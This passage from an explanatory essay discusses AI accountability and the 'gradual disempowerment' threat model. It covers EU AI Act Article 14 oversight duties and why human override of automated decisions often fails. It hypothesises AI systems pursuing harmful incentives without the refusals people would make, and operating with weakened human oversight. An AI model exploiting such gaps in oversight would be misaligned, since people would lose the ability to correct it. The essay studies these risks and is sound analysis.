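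The charity's treasurer could end up in either position. When the anonymous donor complains about the newsletter, the treasurer may blame the agent, while its supplier points out that she wrote its instructions. Or the trustees may hold her responsible for everything the agent does without letting her change its settings. The trustees can avoid both problems by naming one person to hear complaints and giving that person the power to stop the agent and correct its work.

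### Gradual disempowerment

The charities that couldn't stop using agents had lost a choice about grant applications. Some researchers think that whole societies could lose control in a similar way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever rebels and each one does what its owner asks. Their argument has six steps:

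1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, people will have less influence over them of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
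5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people could lose the power to influence what happens, and eventually even to feed themselves.

A weak form of the first step is easy to accept. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the argument but thinks existing institutions often serve people badly, and that life is tolerable because rich societies can afford a lot of bad government.

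Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the second step with a customer who can buy a cup of coffee because she has money, which she has mainly because somebody will pay for her work. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. States also need people as taxpayers, and as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

The argument depends most on its third step. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to answer less to their citizens. This evidence is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote, though pensioners also live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. There is not yet any country where hardly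 anyone's work is needed, so the effect on voters' power is untested.

On the fourth step, a company that makes money from gambling addicts currently needs people to design its games, and some will refuse or do the job half-heartedly. AI systems might do it without hesitation, unless their developers have trained them to refuse.

The natural remedy for wages lost to AI is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. This would protect people's incomes, but it would also make them rely more on the state's goodwill just when the state has less reason to treat them well.

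The last step holds only if all of these protections fail together and people don't react in time. The argument gives reasons to fear this but no way to estimate how likely it is, so its conclusion is much less well supported than its claim that being needed gives people power.

That claim is different from the claim that people lose their skills. If every translator in a country kept her skill by practising without AI, but publishers could get equally good translations for almost nothing, the skill would earn her no wage and a strike by translators would worry nobody. Conversely, the law may still require a hospital to have doctors after they have lost the ability to read scans without AI. Losing skills and no longer being needed are connected through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which companies and students stop paying for training because they expect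 AI to take over the work. Fewer people can then do the work, so the companies need AI more.

Competition drives the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to companies that don't, just as the charity that writes by hand loses to other charities. States would face the same pressure from their rivals.

According to thezvi, the economist Tyler Cowen has objected that people will control AI systems because they will own them, and that the danger seems to require the systems to coordinate against humanity. The second objection fails because the argument does not assume such coordination. Thezvi replies to the first that many owners will let their systems act alone because this makes more money. The history of companies partly supports him. The shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned it but had almost no say in how it ran, although they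 kept the dividends and could sell their shares. If Cowen is right about ownership, the likelier danger is that a few owners gain power over everyone else, which would be bad but different from humanity losing control.

Another reply is that people could use AI to protect themselves. If AI systems really do what their users want, users can ask the systems to read and explain new laws and to warn them when they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But someone has to judge whether such a delegate represents those interests well.

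Voters and customers who depend on AI and can't evaluate what it tells them still vote and buy, but their choices no longer do much to steer governments and companies. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) includes later work on this connection. Krook (2025) argues that people may lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and care for others, and treats this as a risk to humanity in its own right. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, but that study did not look at institutions. Nobody has yet shown that individual dependence on AI leads to a loss of public influence.

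Collins also gives a reason to be cautious about resisting delegation. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical predictions with expert judgement in 1954, and many studies since then have found that the statistical predictions are better in some fields. A court or hospital that kept people in charge to preserve their influence might sometimes make worse decisions about prisoners or patients.

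### A legal right to override

European law tries to keep people in charge of some automated decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess borrowers or mark exams. The maker must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it goes wrong
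- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The act exempts military systems like Maven, and it almost certainly doesn't treat a charity's bookkeeping agent as high-risk.

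The list is better than a right to override alone, because it starts with understanding. But Article 14 can only require that a system make oversight possible. Suppose a bank's system is right about 90 of 100 loan applications, and the officer overseeing it can't tell which ten are wrong. If she overrides ten decisions at random, she will on average correct one mistake and reverse nine correct decisions, leaving 82 right.

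Overriding a yes-or-no decision helps only if the decision is more likely wrong than right. This system is right nine times in ten, so the officer needs evidence more than nine times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right. If she knows she rarely has such evidence, it makes sense for her never to override, and her right to do so has no effect on the outcome. As thezvi points out, she may also expect to lose her job if she keeps challenging the system's decisions and slowing it down.

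In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look safe, and that governments should show evidence that people can oversee a system in the way proposed before adopting it.

An overseer who can't judge single decisions can still make use of a stop button, because some failures are obvious to anyone. The loan officer doesn't need to understand the system to see that it has refused every applicant since Tuesday. She can also act on evidence from outside the system. An applicant may know that the bank has confused her with someone of the same name, and the officer can confirm this from a passport. The sub-postmasters likewise knew they hadn't taken any money, but nobody with the power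 to correct Horizon's figures would listen to them.

The treasurer's donors could help her in the same way. If each receipt showed what the charity thought the gift was for, along with her phone number, the man who sent £500 "for the garden" could ring and tell her if the agent had misunderstood him, but she would have to ring back before anyone spent the money.
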